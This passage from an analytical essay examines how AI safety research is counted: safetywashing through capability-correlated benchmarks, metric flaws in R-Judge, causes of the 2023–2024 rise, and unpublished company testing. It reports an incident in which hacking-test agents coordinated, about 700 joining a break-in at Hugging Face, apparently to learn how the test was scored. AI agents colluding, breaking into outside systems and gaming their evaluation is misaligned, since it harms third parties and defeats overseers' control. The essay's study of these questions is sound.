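| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to get around its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated highly with ability. A company that trained a larger model without any new safety work could expect better scores on the first three benchmarks in the table and describe the model as safer in an abstract. A classifier that reads only abstracts might then count the paper as safety research.

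On the weapons benchmark, by contrast, more capable models usually do worse because they know more about pathogens. Yu and colleagues similarly argue that GPT-5 may score worse than GPT-2 on a safety test because only GPT-5 could help design a weapon. It is therefore hard to produce papers about reducing dangerous knowledge just by making a bigger model, so tail topics are less vulnerable to safetywashing than safety topics in general.

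Readers criticized the method in the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post summarizing the paper. One pointed out that newer models are usually more capable and have also had more safety training, so the two scores could rise together without measuring the same thing. Someone could also lower the correlation by choosing models with unusually heavy safety training. One of Ren's coauthors agreed that the correlations depend on which models are chosen and don't prove causation, but defended them as a practical starting point for asking which problems will persist as models grow.

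Another reader noted that a benchmark can correlate highly with ability and still be nearly useless for safetywashing if scores barely differ between weak and strong models, because it is hard to advertise a gain of half a point as a breakthrough.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the choice of metric matters as much as the choice of subject. It examines R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of an AI agent's actions and decides whether they were unsafe. Models' official scores had a correlation of 0.76 with their scores on a general knowledge test, but the proportion of safe records they correctly called safe had a correlation of only 0.16.

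The official score, F1, combines how many unsafe records a model catches with how often its alarms are right. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time:

F1 = (2 × 0.527 × 1) ÷ (0.527 + 1) = 0.690

Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than this, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. Wang and colleagues also found that three agent-safety benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) reports a similar problem among 56 benchmarks. Tests of the same ability usually ranked models alike, while tests with the same safety label often did not. The safety tests may still be sound, since "bias" or "refusal" can reasonably cover several things, but the low agreement makes a benchmark's label weak evidence of what a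 paper has improved.

This kind of safetywashing probably explains only part of the growth in papers. Alignment training and scalable oversight, two areas where Ren and colleagues found high correlations, make up 23% of Silva's safety papers. Silva also classed general reliability gains separately, partly to keep them out of the safety count. Attacks on language models, where the correlations were low, make up much of the rest. Ren and colleagues did not test interpretability.

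### The jump between 2023 and 2024

In both narrow counts, the safety share rose from 1.5% in 2023 to about 4% in 2024. Relabelling by famous teams and changes in grant applications would more likely have raised it gradually. The release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 fits the timing better. Researchers submitted most of the 2023 papers between September 2022 and May 2023, when few people had had time to finish a study of the new chatbots. By the deadlines for the 2024 conferences, nearly everyone had had access to one for most of a year.

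However, public warnings that AI could cause human extinction also became much more prominent in 2023. Silva notes that the jump fits accounts dating the rise of safety as an institution to that year. A researcher who started a project after reading those warnings in May 2023 would also have published in 2024, so the dates fit growing concern about as well as growing demand.

The size of the jump is more useful than its timing. Suppose half of the worried authors' papers count as safety, along with 1% of everyone else's. To raise the share from 1.5% to 4.0%, the fraction of worried authors would have to rise from 1.0% to 6.1% in one year. The AI Impacts surveys found nothing close to that sixfold increase, since the proportion of authors wanting more safety research rose only from 70% to 72%. If concern stayed the same, the same jump would need the safety share of other authors' papers to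 rise only from 1% to about 3.5%, or one extra safety paper for every 40 they write.

The jump could also have come from a rise in a, as researchers who were already worried began writing safety papers. In 2023, about 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly bad outcome. If all of them count as worried authors and nobody else writes safety papers, raising a from 3.75% to 10% would account for the whole jump. Many of them might have wanted to work on the problem for years but lacked a model worth testing.

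The number of safety papers probably jumped both because more people had started to worry and because safety research had become easier and more rewarding. The second cause probably contributed much more, since most of the new papers have no link to a safety organization.

### Work that conference counts miss

Some of the most direct work on catastrophes never appears at a conference. Silva describes the safety frameworks of leading AI companies, which are internal policies that usually focus on weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and loss of control. Each framework sets thresholds at which the company must act, so the company has to test whether a new model has reached them. Companies report many of these tests in system cards, which accompany new models and describe their abilities and risks.

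Conference counts leave out system cards, and Strauss and colleagues excluded them even from their count of company research. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute also test models for dangerous capabilities and publish some of the results. Nobody appears to have counted system cards or these government reports by topic over time.

Dangerous capabilities can get more attention outside the proceedings. Of Delaney and colleagues' 80 papers, nine (11%) tested for dangerous capabilities, compared with 0.5% of Silva's safety papers and 2.4% of the tracker's. The comparison is rough because Delaney and colleagues counted only work relevant to large-scale risks, which leaves many papers out of the total. Even so, a gap this large suggests that companies wrote about dangerous capabilities mostly outside the main conferences.

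The 80 papers also understate how much safety research the companies did. Delaney and colleagues note that companies may keep this research private because publishing it could reveal how to defeat a safeguard, help a competitor build a better model or give useful information to a foreign government. Researchers may also not want to spend weeks writing a paper. The first reason applies especially to work on misuse, so the most dangerous areas could have the fewest published papers.

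Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks about how people use their work. Those in industry described internal evaluations based on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback, and did not use published benchmarks to make decisions about their own products. One participant saw many published safety benchmarks as part of a public relations campaign. The sample is very small, and the participants' benchmarks covered subjects such as mental health and bias. But if the pattern is common, published papers are a poor guide to how much safety testing companies do.

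Newer counts exist, but none is a good replacement. Strauss and colleagues found 383 safety and reliability papers from five companies up to March 2025, using a much broader definition than Delaney and colleagues. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a January 2026 blog post, used a language model to judge the titles of 59 publications from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 from DeepMind. It found that safety's share was falling at Anthropic, rising at OpenAI and rising slightly at DeepMind.

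Anthropic may simply have started publishing more about its products, as the post acknowledges. The post also counts a short article on a company's website the same as a full research paper, which it calls its biggest fault. The same publication could look like an increase or a decrease in safety work, depending on the company's publishing habits.

An author who worries about catastrophes but writes only preprints or forum posts lowers a in the formula. But a system card would count as attention to catastrophe even if the company wrote it to satisfy regulators or reassure customers. Counting all these documents together would measure attention better, but it would not show how many of their authors are worried.

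### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation in August. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated, but they exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored.

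Researchers had studied parts of this failure before. In 2019, the SafeML organizers were already asking about systems that score points in unintended ways. But research on how several agents behave together was scarce. Silva found 19 papers mainly about multi-agent safety among 2,182 from 2020 to 2025, and the tracker listed 45 among 2,328, with NeurIPS 2026 still to come. For AI control, Silva found 2 papers and the tracker listed 9.

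Delaney and colleagues found no papers on either subject from the three companies they reviewed, including OpenAI. They listed multi-agent safety among the areas where companies had little incentive to do more, and warned that progress could be slow without outside funding. Their search ended two years before the break-in, so OpenAI may have done such work since.

Tests of AI agents had a related gap. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), 34 of 40 benchmarks ran in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from real systems, and 26 gave agents a restricted set of tools. These are sensible precautions, but an agent with a few approved tools in a simulated office has little opportunity to break into another company's systems. Few of the benchmarks gave more weight to severe failures than to minor ones. In several, agents took actions they had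 recognized as unsafe, which was some warning that their stated judgment would not restrain them.

The proceedings had therefore covered the elements of the break-in but apparently included little that resembled the whole event. Topic labels can't prove that no such paper existed, since a relevant experiment may be in a paper on red-teaming or cybersecurity. More papers might not have prevented the break-in, which was far less harmful than the disasters that dominate discussions of tail risk.

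The incident will be a useful test of how the counts respond. NeurIPS usually closes main-track submissions in May, so ICLR in 2027 is probably the first of the three conferences that can accept main-track papers about it. A sudden increase there in papers on multi-agent safety would be good evidence that a visible failure attracts attention, although some researchers will have chosen the subject because it was in the news.

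### Tests that could separate the explanations

One test of growing concern about catastrophe is whether tail topics, such as control, scheming and biological risk, make up a larger share of all accepted papers over time. Demand for better chatbots should mostly increase work on red-teaming, alignment training and safeguards, while growing concern about catastrophe should also increase work on the tail topics. The 28 tail papers in Silva's count and the 101 in the tracker are too few to show a detailed trend, but the yearly figures could show a large change.

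Chance could easily explain an increase from 5 to 10 tail papers in a year. An increase from 20 to 40 would be much harder to attribute to chance, because the difference would be about 2.6 times the statistical uncertainty. Of the four topics, dangerous-capability evaluations are the least reliable measure of concern, because company policies require them. Control is probably the most reliable, as it has few commercial uses so far.

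Another test is to look at why authors say they did the work. In the invented example at the start, worried authors wrote all the safety papers when the share was 0.3%. When it reached 6.0%, they wrote only 5% of them:

c·a ÷ s = (0.05 × 0.06) ÷ 0.06 = 5%

The proportion of safety papers that give catastrophe as a reason should have fallen sharply if b caused the growth, and stayed about the same or risen if c did.

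Silva's motivation score doesn't settle this, because it measures how important safety is to a paper but not why it is important. In Silva's count, 37% of safety abstracts describe no harm. Only 11.3% mention harm to people or social groups, almost the same as the 10.6% in 2020–2022, but that category excludes general references to catastrophic risk.

A better version would have a language model read each introduction and copy the shortest phrase that gives a catastrophic risk as a reason for the work, or record that there is none. Silva used this method for papers about race. The copied phrases make the labels easy to check. Authors may still add or omit a sentence about extinction to please a reviewer. If reviewers' tastes didn't change much, the trend in the counts would be more reliable than their level.

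The most direct test would match authors' survey answers to their papers, which would measure a and b instead of guessing them. Suppose each of the 1,580 respondents to the 2024 AI Impacts survey had one paper, and half of them worried seriously about catastrophe. If 9% of the worried half's papers and 3% of the other half's were about safety, the two groups would have about 71 and 24 safety papers. The 6-percentage-point gap would have a margin of error of about 2.3 points, so a survey of this size could detect it.

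Repeating this in each round would show whether a, b or c had changed. Each round would need to use the same definition of concern and account for people who became worried because they had started working on safety. Following the same researchers over several years would help identify them. AI Impacts already finds the people it surveys through their published papers, so it could do the matching itself and publish only the totals.
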